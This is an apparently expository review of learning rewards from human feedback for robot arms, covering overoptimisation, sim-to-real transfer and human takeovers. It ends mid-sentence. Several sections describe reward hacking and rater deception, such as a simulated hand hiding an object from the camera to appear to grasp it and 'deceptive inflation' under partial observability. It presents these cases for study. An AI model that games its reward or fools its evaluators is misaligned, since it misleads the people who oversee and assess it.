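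The model's average error on random attempts is 0.003, and if it is tested on 100 of them, there is an 82% chance that none of them will have the cup on the rim. But the policy with the highest predicted reward balances the cup on the rim every time, so the model's average error on that policy's attempts is 1.5, 500 times as large.

One remedy is to limit how far training can move the policy. Engineers often subtract a penalty for departing from the starting policy $\pi_0$, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the penalty has weight $\beta$, the best policy produces outcome $x$ with probability

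$$\pi(x) = \frac{\pi_0(x)\, e^{\hat r(x)/\beta}}{\sum_{x'} \pi_0(x')\, e^{\hat r(x')/\beta}}$$

A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further:

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Middle | Rim | Misses | Average predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 0.2% | 79.8% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 2% | 34% | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 1.03 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 1.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0% | 1.50 |

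The predicted reward rises throughout, while real success rises to 87% and then collapses, a failure called overoptimisation. The predicted reward doesn't show the collapse, so somebody has to keep checking real attempts to know when to stop.

Fluri, Lang and Abate (2024), in *The Perils Of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that a low enough average error on the test data guarantees a good policy. The rarer the bad cases are, the lower the error must be. In the example, the rim stops scoring higher than the middle once the average error is below 0.002. If cups landed on the rim a tenth as often, the error would have to be below 0.0002.

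### The hand in front of the camera

Raters can also introduce errors into the reward. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the raters to be grasping it.

The first cause was that raters couldn't see depth. A camera records a point's sideways offset divided by its distance. A gripper 5 centimetres off-centre at half a metre therefore appears in the same place as a cup 10 centimetres off-centre at one metre. A rater can't tell from that picture whether the gripper is touching the cup.

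The second cause was that the learner's reward depended on how the attempt looked to the raters. Each mistaken approval raised the reward for blocking the view, so training produced more of it. If the raters had only been ranking finished policies, their mistake would just have placed one policy too high. The policy could learn to block the view without any concept of a rater, because doing so was easier than grasping and got the same approval.

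OpenAI dealt with the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help raters judge depth, but did not report measurements of the effect. A second camera to one side should also help, because it would show the gap between a gripper and a cup that line up from the front. Fingers that touch the cup without holding it could still look right from both angles, so in simulation the rater's screen could also show the contact forces.

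These remedies address only the first cause. The learner still gets its reward for appearance, so any remaining blind spot can be exploited.

### When raters see less than the policy

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes the general case where a policy has access to the full state and raters see only part of it. This is common in simulation, where the policy may use privileged state while raters watch a video.

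They assume that a rater who sees observations $o$ forms a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about what really happened, and judges the attempt by its expected return under that belief. Ordinary reward learning then recovers the apparent return instead of the true return $G$:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Suppose a successful grasp earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, and the arm succeeds in 60% of attempts in full view. If it blocks the view instead, it never grasps the cup, but a trusting rater believes with probability 0.8 that it has. Blocking the view has an apparent return of 0.8, compared with 0.6 for an attempt in full view. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy raises its apparent return by making raters overestimate its true return more.

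A suspicious rater causes the opposite problem. Suppose the arm always grasps the cup, but its gripper hides the cup, and the rater thinks there is only a 0.3 probability that the grasp succeeded. The arm could turn to show the cup, but this wastes time and lowers the true return from 1 to 0.8. The policy learns to do it anyway because it raises the apparent return from 0.3 to 0.8. The paper calls this overjustification.

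Their main theorem is that if reward learning leads to a worse policy in this setting, at least one of these two things has happened. The reason is short. Let $J$ be a policy's average true return, $J_{\text{obs}}$ its average apparent return, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ the average amounts by which raters overestimate and underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

The learned policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ than the truly best policy but a lower $J$, so it must have a higher $E^+$ or a lower $E^-$.

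The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a fully optimised policy, raters who follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and scenes that always produce the same observations. It identifies a kind of failure but does not establish its frequency or severity. If raters reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the policy behaved, their estimates would be right on average, so the problem would disappear.

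Including the rater's belief in the reward model may help, but even a perfectly known belief may not be enough to determine the reward. If the trusting rater values the blocked view at 0.8, a hidden grasp could be worth 1 and a hidden miss 0. The value would also be 0.8 if a hidden grasp were worth 0.75 and a hidden miss 1, but in that case the arm should miss on purpose. Comparisons can't rule out the second possibility unless the reward model also assumes that a grasp is worth the same whether or not anyone sees it.

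Lang and colleagues tried modelling the rater's belief on four small problems in which a software agent installs packages and a simulated rater reads the log. This method found the best policy in three of the problems, while ordinary reward learning found it in none, though they attribute one of the three successes to luck. They also prove that small errors in the assumed belief do little harm if the comparisons determine the return. The experiments include no robots, and real raters' beliefs would be much harder to write down.

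### Accurate predictions from the wrong cause

Better cameras wouldn't fix every reward model. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave reward models 52,326 comparisons labelled correctly by the simulator's true reward. The models also received all the information they needed to work out that reward. They still led to poor policies on three simulated tasks:

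| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Each reward model scored its own poor policy above the policy trained on the true reward, so the reinforcement learning had done its job.

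In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the recordings. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, with negative values behind it. The true reward includes $-|d|$, which is highest at the mouth, but $-d$ fits the same recordings equally well. The two differ only behind the mouth, where at 20 centimetres $-|d|$ is −20 and $-d$ is +20. The robot therefore learned to bring the spoon towards the head and even behind it. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because fast joint movement had coincided with slightly higher rewards in the recordings.

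More comparisons of the same kind raised success on the feeding task from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set, but made almost no difference on the scratching task. A larger network could match the true reward better on the recordings but worse in the situations that the trained policy reached. A simulated running robot was an exception, as its reward model was roughly right with enough comparisons, probably because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

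A reward model can also be wrong because it lacks relevant information. In another feeding test, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model had information about the food and 4.0% when it didn't. Without that information, the robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The policy itself didn't need the information, since a policy trained without it on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time.

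Tien and colleagues tried two general remedies, and neither worked. One was to gather fresh labels on the policy's current behaviour, but success stayed low even after 50 rounds that each added ten new attempts. Christiano and colleagues had found that labels collected only at the start gave poor results, so fresh labels seem to be necessary but not always sufficient.

The other remedy, a penalty for leaving the situations in the recordings, made performance worse. A second network, trained once and then frozen, estimated how far the policy had strayed, and the policy apparently exploited that network too. The KL limit in the cup example might still work, because an algorithm can calculate it directly from the two policies' action probabilities.

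Changing the reward model's inputs worked better. Removing irrelevant measurements, such as joint speeds, greatly improved reaching, and adding a signal for when the robot has just scratched the right place greatly improved scratching. Both changes require someone to know what matters, which is part of what the reward model was meant to learn from the comparisons.

Even a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a policy learns the right goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. The player can learn to run right rather than to get the coin.

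### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Engineers who write the reward themselves usually train a policy, watch how it behaves and adjust the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their latest reward this way.

They then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for a small grid world. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of the 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and food and water are in different corners. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

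Even so, 53% of participants submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong in at least one layout of the grid. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. This ranks the states sensibly, but the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, because the 0.3 earned at each step accumulates. Most participants ranked states in this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

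Tuning can also fit a reward to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. A reward could count as clearly better with only four more well-fed steps per 200-step attempt, so the 68% may include some minor losses. Others were severe, as when one participant's discarded reward averaged about 28 well-fed steps per attempt with one algorithm and the submitted reward averaged 0.2.

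In a separate test of 5,196 rewards, Booth and colleagues changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8. The rankings of the rewards under the two discount factors had a correlation of 0.07. All this evidence comes from one grid world, but it suggests that an engineer who tunes a reward by watching a robot should retest it with another algorithm and discount factor. For small problems, the engineer can also check the reward by using a planner to find the best policy under it, as the researchers did to identify faulty rewards.

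### Exploiting a vision-language model's scores

Some of these problems also occur when robots that work from camera images are trained with VLM rewards. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) trained a policy on a simulated nut-assembly task, using only a VLM's judgement of whether the task was complete as the reward. The VLM often reported success too early, and the policy learned to trigger these false reports and never solved the task. The paper addresses this by using demonstrations to improve the VLM's prompt.

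*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that VLMs can give the same attempt contradictory rewards when the instruction is paraphrased. If training always uses one wording, any error tied to that wording stays fixed, and a policy can exploit it.

False successes show up as a low success rate, but *CriticHack* (2026) describes a problem that is harder to notice. It fine-tuned a policy to open a drawer, using rewards from ROBOMETER, the model that had given no false successes in Liang and colleagues' bowl trial. Task success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the policy also acted on the wrong object more often. The same thing happened on a physical robot and with rewards from RoboReward 8B, a related model of which had made wrong-object errors before.

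This can happen even if the reward model scores successes highest. Suppose that 30% of early attempts succeed and score 0.9, 10% move the wrong object and score 0.8, and 60% achieve nothing and score 0.1. Training with the KL formula and a $\beta$ of 0.5 changes the shares to about 60%, 16% and 24%. The wrong-object attempts increase because they replace attempts that scored much lower. The success rate also doubles, so anyone tracking only that rate would miss the increase in wrong-object attempts.

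A limit on policy change helps little here, because the error is common from the start and grows as soon as training begins. But engineers can find a common error before training by scoring the initial policy's attempts, as *CriticHack* proposes. This check would probably miss the cup on the rim, which occurs once in 500 attempts, so it complements the limit.

The paper's fix needs no human labels. Software redraws the camera images so that every object the instruction doesn't name is back in its original place, and the reward model scores the attempt again. If the arm moved the teapot instead of the cup, the redrawn images look as if nothing happened, so the score should fall. The fix removed the increase in wrong-object behaviour on both tasks tested and on the physical robot.

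### Exploits in generated video

Some projects replace the physics simulator with a world model that generates video of what the robot's actions would cause. In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve such video generators and examined which videos earned undeserved rewards. In some, blur, shadows or other objects hid physical defects, much like the hand in front of the camera. Others showed almost no movement, simplified the background or broke physical laws. The policy exploiting the reward here is the video generator, not a robot, but a robot that practised in such videos could learn from physically impossible events.

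Their own reward separates what happened from what should have happened. A VLM first describes the video without seeing the instruction, then checks the description and images against a fixed list of requirements. The basic score is

$$R = (0.7\,T + 0.2\,P + 0.1\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P)$$

where $T$ is task completion, $P$ physical plausibility and $V$ visual quality. A clear, plausible video of a failed attempt has $T = 0$ and $P = V = 1$, so it would still earn 0.3. Li and colleagues therefore add a gate that sets the reward to zero if the task has failed or the video doesn't show enough to tell.

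On 60 clips that deserved no reward, the gate cut the number rewarded from 48 to 0 with one VLM and from 51 to 3 with another. It did not increase the number wrongly rejected among the 20 clips that showed real progress. The evidence is weaker than it appears, because the reference labels were generated automatically and the researchers had used the clips while developing the method.

Giving no reward for what the camera can't see would have removed the benefit of blocking the camera in the 2017 case. By Lang's argument, though, this amounts to using a completely suspicious rater, and a robot might waste time showing the camera a cup it has already grasped.

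### Combining several scores

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. If three models give the cup on the rim 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is 0.67 and the rim no longer scores higher than the middle of the saucer. This works only if the models make different mistakes. Three models trained on recordings of spoons approaching from the front could all learn to reward moving the spoon behind the head. Averaging also didn't make up for missing labels in Pong. Christiano and colleagues averaged several models, but collecting labels only early in training still led to the endless volleys.

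Keeping separate scores for speed, care and other qualities might also reduce exploitation. Torne and colleagues argue that merging the scores makes exploitation more likely, but they measured task success, not exploitation. Each separate score can also have errors. Their policy is less able to exploit such errors because it imitates recorded attempts, and this limit may explain their good results as much as the separate scores do.

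## What is lost between simulation and the physical robot

Even when the reward is right and the simulated arm sets the cup gently on its saucer in every attempt, the physical arm may drop it, because a simulator differs from a kitchen in how objects respond to forces and in what the cameras show. The reward and the raters' judgement can also change between simulation and the physical robot, although these changes get less attention. Researchers call the combined effect the sim-to-real gap.

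### One cup, four differences

The best-known differences are in dynamics, meaning how forces produce motion. A 350-gram cup weighs about 3.4 newtons. Two fingertips, each pressing with force $N$, can hold it only if $2\mu N$ is at least that much, where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. If $\mu$ is 0.6 in the simulator, a grip of 3.5 newtons can support 4.2 newtons, enough to hold the cup. If real glazed china has a $\mu$ of 0.4, the same grip supports only 2.8 newtons and the cup slips. Delay also matters, because an arm that lowers the cup at 20 centimetres a second and responds 50 milliseconds late travels an extra centimetre, enough to hit the saucer.

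Perception on the physical robot differs from perception in simulation because real china reflects the window and real cameras get knocked out of alignment. If a camera tilts by one degree, a cup 60 centimetres away appears about a centimetre from its true position.

The reward can't be computed as it was in simulation, because the privileged state is no longer available. For example, an arm without force sensors can't measure how hard the cup hits the saucer. The policy can still act without the reward, but nobody can automatically check whether its actions would earn that reward. Further training needs another source of feedback, such as a person's verdicts, a model that scores camera images or, as in the TRANSIC method, people's corrections on the physical robot. A reward model trained on simulated images also has its own perception gap between simulated and real images.

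Finally, people may judge a movement differently on a screen than in person. An arm that swings a cup past a seated figure at one metre a second, 30 centimetres from the face, may look quick and tidy on a screen. Someone in that chair would hear the motors and would have only 0.3 seconds, barely enough time to react, if the arm turned towards them. A reward learned from on-screen ratings could therefore favour movements that frighten people.

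To measure this effect, researchers would need people to rate the same movement in simulation, on video and in person beside the arm. RoboArena's raters worked with physical robots, while RobotArena ∞'s raters watched simulated ones. But the two groups judged different policies on different tasks, so comparing their answers can't isolate the effect of being in the room with the robot.

### Adjusting the simulator and the training

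Engineers can measure the real machine and adjust the simulator to match, which they call system identification. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, did this for two types of robot:

1. They took recordings of the real robot that contained both the commands and the gripper positions that followed.
2. They sent the same commands to the simulated robot, without correcting it along the way.
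3. They measured how far apart the two gripper paths were.
4. They changed the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints and repeated the process, searching for the closest match.

The quantity to minimise works out as

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\Big(\lVert x_i - x'_i\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_i\Big)$$

where $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the real and simulated gripper positions, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between the two grippers' orientations. With positions in metres and angles in radians, an error of one centimetre counts as much as a rotation of just over one degree.

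This took little extra work because the recordings already existed. But the search adjusted only how the joints respond to commands, so it corrected nothing else. The friction between fingertips and china has to be measured separately, and measured again for a different cup.

Domain randomisation doesn't require exact values. Before each attempt, the simulator draws the friction, the cup's weight, the lighting and other settings at random from ranges that an engineer has chosen. The policy isn't told what they are, so it has to do well on average:

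$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\big[V^\pi(\xi)\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is one set of settings, $p$ is the distribution they come from, and $V^\pi(\xi)$ is the policy's expected return under those settings. Developers hope the real kitchen will resemble one of the sampled settings.

Randomisation requires extra training and produces a policy that is overcautious or uses too much force. If the friction coefficient can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, a grip that never slips needs 8.6 newtons. That is twice what the real cup needs, and it might crush a paper cup. Randomisation also can't prepare the policy for an effect that the simulator leaves out.

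Teacher-student training, the two-stage arrangement from the first section, deals with the loss of privileged state. Once the teacher has learned the task from exact information, the student's training usually works as follows:

1. The student attempts the task in simulation, using only images and joint readings.
2. Software records what the teacher would have done at each moment of that attempt.
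3. The student trains to choose the same actions from its own observations.

This takes two rounds of training, and the student can't copy a decision that depends on something it can't observe. For example, the teacher might carry full cups slowly and empty ones quickly. If the student's cameras can't see inside the cup, its training data pairs the same images with two different speeds. The student may learn a speed between the two, which is too fast for a full cup.

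### DrEureka

Somebody has to decide which settings to randomise and how widely. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, had GPT-4 do this as well as write the reward:

1. GPT-4 writes reward code by the Eureka method, with an added instruction to consider safety terms, for example for smooth and stable movement.
2. A policy trained on this reward runs in altered simulators, each with one setting changed. The values at which it still succeeds become the limits for that setting.
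3. GPT-4 chooses which settings to randomise and picks ranges within those limits. It does this 16 times, and a new policy trains with each choice.

They tested the method on a small four-legged robot that was supposed to walk at 2 metres a second along a 5-metre track. These are the results on the physical robot:

| Reward | Randomisation | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by people | Designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |
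| Eureka, no safety instruction | None | 0 | 0 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Full limits from stage 2 | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice without the limits | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice, average of 16 | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's choice, best of 16 | 1.83 | 5.00 |

The safety instruction seems to have mattered more than the randomisation. When trained without randomisation, the robot failed to walk with Eureka's reward but reached 1.21 metres a second with DrEureka's. This is probably because a simulated robot can overstrain its motors without damaging them, so a reward chosen only for its results in simulation need not discourage overstraining. Randomising over the full limits also made the robot push harder than necessary, similar to the overly firm grip on the cup.

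When GPT-4 chose ranges without the limits from stage 2, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously on the real robot, and many immediately tripped the motors' power protection. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic way to pick the best policy before deployment. They ran all 16 on hardware to find it, so the average is the fairer comparison with the human design.

In a second test, a robot hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as possible. The human design turned it 3.24 radians, or about half a turn. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.67 radians, and the best turned it 9.39, nearly three times as far as the human design. The paper's introduction describes the best result as "nearly 300% more", but the increase is 190%. DrEureka's policies held the cube for only 16.3 seconds on average, while the human design held it for the full 20.

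Simulated results can also be too pessimistic. When the four-legged robot had to balance on a yoga ball, it lasted 10.7 seconds on average in simulation and 15.4 in the laboratory. The simulator couldn't model the soft ball properly, but it subjected the robot to a wide range of disturbances. In the laboratory, a loose strap connected the robot to a person in case it fell.

### A humanoid that fetches bowls

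Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FetchMan*, trained a humanoid robot entirely in simulation to walk up to a bowl and pick it up. Unlike DrEureka's policies, this one used cameras, which were mounted on the robot's head and wrist. The policy learned to imitate 150,000 demonstrations produced by a scripted controller with access to exact positions. The demonstrations took place in about as many scenes, with random textures, lighting, camera positions and table heights.

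Imitation soon reached the limit described above for students. The script reaches, lowers the hand, closes the gripper and lifts in a fixed order, and it tracks which stage it is in. The policy has to infer the stage from its current observation, and it tended to start grasping when the bowl was near but still out of reach. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 5,000 to 50,000 raised success in simulation from 40% to 67%, but increasing it to 150,000 brought no further improvement.

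Rayyan and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a successful fetch and 0 otherwise. They ran eight attempts from an identical starting state, which is easy in simulation and infeasible with a real robot, and compared each attempt's reward with the group's:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets a score of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat what worked. This raised the success rate in simulation to 83%.

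The same training barely improved the policy that had seen only 5,000 demonstrations. Rayyan and colleagues suggest that in too many of its groups every attempt failed, which left nothing to compare. But if that policy had had a 40% chance of success from every start, about 98% of groups would have contained both successes and failures. Their explanation works only if the successes were concentrated in a few easy scenes.

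They ran the policies on a physical robot in rooms that had played no part in training:

| Policy | Simulated success | Real success | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 83% | 73.3% | 30 |
| Imitation | 67% | 56.7% | 30 |
| Imitation, absolute joint targets | 45% | 0% | 10 |
| Imitation, different image encoder | 42% | 0% | 10 |

The main policy lost about ten points, which is roughly the size of the statistical uncertainty. The 83% is also probably a little high, because it comes from the version of the policy that did best on those 100 simulated starts. The transfer is impressive, though only for bowls. A version trained on many kinds of object succeeded in 62% of simulated attempts. It fetched several kinds of real object, but less reliably than the bowl policy, and the paper gives no success rate for it on the physical robot.

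The two policies that never succeeded on the physical robot are more important for safety. One used a different network to process the images, and the other predicted joint positions directly instead of changes from the current ones. Both looked mediocre in simulation, where their scores suggested they would manage four or five bowls in ten trials. Ten failures in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, which is still far below the simulated 42%.

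### Whether a simulated test predicts a real one

Researchers judge a simulator's value for testing by running several policies both in simulation and on hardware, then comparing the results. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)(R_i - \bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}}$$

where $S_i$ and $R_i$ are policy $i$'s simulated and real success rates. A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line.

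If the aim is to choose the best policy, the order matters more than the line. Li and colleagues therefore introduced the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\ |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\big]$$

This metric takes the worst ordering mistake involving each policy, measured by the real difference in success between the two misordered policies, and averages it over all policies. A score of zero means there are no ordering mistakes.

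Suppose three policies, A, B and C, put the cup on its saucer in 80%, 50% and 45% of real attempts. Three simulators might give these results:

| | A | B | C | $r$ | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 80% | 50% | 45% | | |
| Simulator 1 | 70% | 30% | 40% | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Simulator 2 | 40% | 60% | 30% | −0.06 | 0.20 |
| Simulator 3 | 95% | 65% | 60% | 1.00 | 0 |

Simulators 1 and 2 each rank one pair of policies in the wrong order. Simulator 1 swaps B and C, which are nearly equal, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3. Simulator 2 swaps A and B, which would lead someone to choose a policy that is 30 points worse.

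Simulator 3 has perfect scores on both measures, yet policy A fails in 5% of simulated attempts and 20% of real ones. A correct ranking does not imply a correct success rate, so neither measure can show whether a policy is safe enough to use. In a real example, the simulated and real results of the four FetchMan policies have a correlation of 0.98 and an MMRV of 0, even though two of the policies never fetched a real bowl.

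Li and colleagues developed MMRV for SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real recordings. They matched the simulated joints to the real robot's, placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects, and copied textures from real images. In 2024 they reported a strong correlation between simulated and real results over about 1,500 attempts.

Later tests were less favourable to SIMPLER. *AutoEval* (2025) found that SIMPLER's results matched human-run tests less closely than results from AutoEval's automated physical robots did. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three simulators on five newer VLA policies. SIMPLER had an average correlation of 0.40 and an MMRV of 0.128, while REALM, a more realistic simulator, had 0.79 and 0.030. A small amount of extra training on REALM's images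 improved these to 0.88 and 0.015, probably by reducing failures caused only by unfamiliar-looking images. Each combination of policy, task and disturbance had only five attempts on the real robot, so small differences in these figures mean little.

### Two tests from September 2026

*H2RBench* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods for teaching robots from videos of people, using four tasks such as putting a mug on a plate. Across all the tasks, success in simulation and success on the real robot had a correlation of 0.89. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), a measure of ranking errors where lower is better, was 0.06.

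The correlation comes from pooling 16 combinations of method and task, and the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The best method succeeded in 82% of simulated attempts with the mug but 35% at putting a ring on a peg. A simulator that reproduced the difficulty of each task but not the differences between methods could still get a high correlation.

MMRV avoids this problem because Xiao and colleagues calculate it within each task. It was 0 for the mug but 0.17 for stacking one bowl on another, which requires more precise alignment and stable contact. They had already adjusted the friction of some objects and of the fingertips by hand. The mug result is encouraging for coarse placement, but the bowl result is a better guide to how well a simulator predicts gentle placement on a saucer.

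Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *R2S-Eval*, report much closer agreement for six VLA policies on seven tasks. These are the results for putting a cup on a plate:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 80% | 79% |
| π0.5 | 75% | 75.5% |
| π0 | 60% | 63.5% |
| OpenVLA | 10% | 8.5% |
| NORA-Long | 5% | 6% |
| SmolVLA | 5% | 2.5% |

Across all tasks, real and simulated results differed by 2.13 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. This agreement looks too close for the number of trials, which was 20 for each real figure and 200 for each simulated one. Even with a perfect simulator, chance should make the results for the three better policies differ by about 9 points on average, but the reported differences average 2.5. Something other than independent sampling may have reduced the differences, and someone should repeat the test before relying on these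 figures.

Both projects also trained separate policies for simulation and for the real robot. They therefore tested whether a method or model that does well in simulation also does well when trained on real data. Neither tested whether a single policy behaves the same way in both settings, which someone needs to know before running a simulation-trained policy on a real arm.

Wang and colleagues also had eight VLMs compare pairs of videos from the matched simulator. On average, the VLMs' choices agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 91.9% of 200 pairs. Agreement was 82.9% on another set of simulated tasks, where the policies were closer in quality, so part of the higher figure may reflect easy choices between a policy that usually succeeds and one that hardly moves. The annotators watched the same kind of video as the VLMs, so the agreement doesn't show whether someone watching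 the physical robot would have made the same choices.

### Practising in generated video

A robot can also practise in a world model, the kind of video generator described in the previous section. The network has learned from video. Given the current image and the robot's next action, it generates the frames that should follow. The policy then uses those frames to choose another action, and the loop repeats. The main attraction is that nobody has to write equations for sloshing tea or a crumpled napkin.

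The disadvantage for human feedback is that generated video contains no privileged state. It has no variable for the cup's position or the force on the saucer, so people and reward models have to judge from the images alone. The images show whether the cup ends up on the saucer and whether it passes through somebody's hand on the way, but not how hard the fingers squeeze.

The other danger is the physically impossible events described in the previous section. If the cup in a video sticks to the gripper before the fingers have closed, a policy that practises in that video gets a reward for lifting the cup and never learns to grip it. Longer attempts are more likely to contain such an event. If the chance is 2% in each second of video, about 45% of 30-second attempts will contain at least one.

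General-purpose video scorers don't reliably catch such events. In *Reward as an Agent*, Li and colleagues tested two of them, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, on the 60 clips that deserved no reward. Both gave every clip a positive score. UnifiedReward-Flex scored one clip 3 out of 5 for physics even though the clip broke physical laws.

Li and colleagues' own system withholds reward for failed or unclear attempts, and it also gives the VLM two tools. One tracks points from frame to frame, and the other measures how much the video departs from a second model's predictions. Li and colleagues warn that neither proves that contact occurred or that the physics is valid. Without the rule on withholding reward, giving the better VLM both tools raised false rewards from 35 to 40 of the 60 clips. With the rule and both tools there were no false rewards, and removing either tool led to five or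 six. The tools therefore seem to help a little once the rule is in place, but the rule prevents most of the false rewards.

Training with this reward improved three video generators by 0.8 to 3.1 percentage points on automatically scored questions about robot videos. This modest gain doesn't show that a robot trained with these videos would work better on a real table.

People who rate generated attempts need a way to flag physically impossible events. Otherwise, they have to count a cup that melts into the table as the robot's failure, or a cup that leaps into its hand as a success. Their reports will still be imperfect, since the annotators for *RoboGaze* agreed less closely on when implausible events took place than on when the task went wrong. Engineers must then decide what to do with the flagged attempts. Discarding them avoids penalizing the policy for the generator's mistakes. Giving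 them no reward discourages the policy from learning to exploit those mistakes, so it is the safer option if the policy has already begun to do so.

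## Corrections, takeovers and learning on the physical robot

A person standing beside a robot arm can correct its movements as well as rate them. If a cup it is carrying starts to tilt, they can take the controls, level the cup and hand control back. This takeover, also called an intervention, prevents the accident and produces a recording the policy can learn from. Because the recording comes from the real robot, it also captures physical effects that the simulator got wrong, even if nobody has identified them.

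### Three conclusions from one takeover

Suppose the arm carries the cup for ten seconds. The cup starts to tilt at second 6, and the person takes over at second 7, levels it and lets go at second 9. Researchers draw up to three conclusions from this:

| Conclusion | Training signal | When it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's behaviour just before second 7 was unacceptable | A cost on those moments | The person acted late, so the mistake lies further back |
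| The person's actions were better than the robot's | Copying them, or preferring them to what the robot was about to do | The person was clumsy, or only rescued a bad situation |
| Whatever the person let pass was acceptable | Weak approval of those moments | The person had stopped watching |

HG-DAgger, a method from 2019, uses only the second conclusion. It adds the person's actions to the demonstrations and trains the policy to copy them all. This gives the policy examples of how to recover from its own mistakes, which smooth demonstrations lack. But if people always act late, the examples all begin in an emergency. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes a robot that veers off its path until someone steps in just before it hits a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees, but not necessarily to stay on the path.

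Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), from 2020, uses all three conclusions. It marks the moments just before a takeover as bad and moments well away from one as good. That works if people step in promptly, but they get distracted or wait to see whether the robot will recover by itself. They probably do this more as the robot improves and they come to trust it.

### Learning from late takeovers

Zhu and colleagues model the person as someone who tolerates a certain amount of error. A takeover happens at time $t$ when the error accumulated over the last $w$ steps exceeds a threshold $\alpha$:

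$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c(s_i, a_i) > \alpha$$

Here $c$ is the cost that the person would assign to one action. An attentive person has a low threshold and a distracted one has a high threshold. After each takeover, or at the end of the session, the person estimates how late they were on a four-point scale:

1. The robot made a minor mistake.
2. It made a significant mistake, such as one that would have led to a crash within ten steps.
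3. It was in a critical state and needed immediate help.
4. It had already crashed, or the person couldn't prevent the crash.

These labels determine which stretches of behaviour the algorithm can compare. If a takeover came at level 3, the stretch before it must contain more error than any stretch that a person with a threshold of 3 or lower allowed to continue. But a stretch that made an attentive person take over at level 1 may be better than one that a distracted person allowed to continue, so the algorithm doesn't compare them.

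The Bradley-Terry loss then fits a cost to every step, much as it fits a reward to clips. Steps that often precede takeovers but rarely occur elsewhere get a high cost. The algorithm also adds random noise to the person's actions and trains the cost to equal the size of the noise, which keeps the cost realistic. Finally, the policy learns to copy the person's actions where there are any, and to keep the predicted cost low everywhere.

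People supervised a simulated car in three traffic scenes. An attempt ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side:

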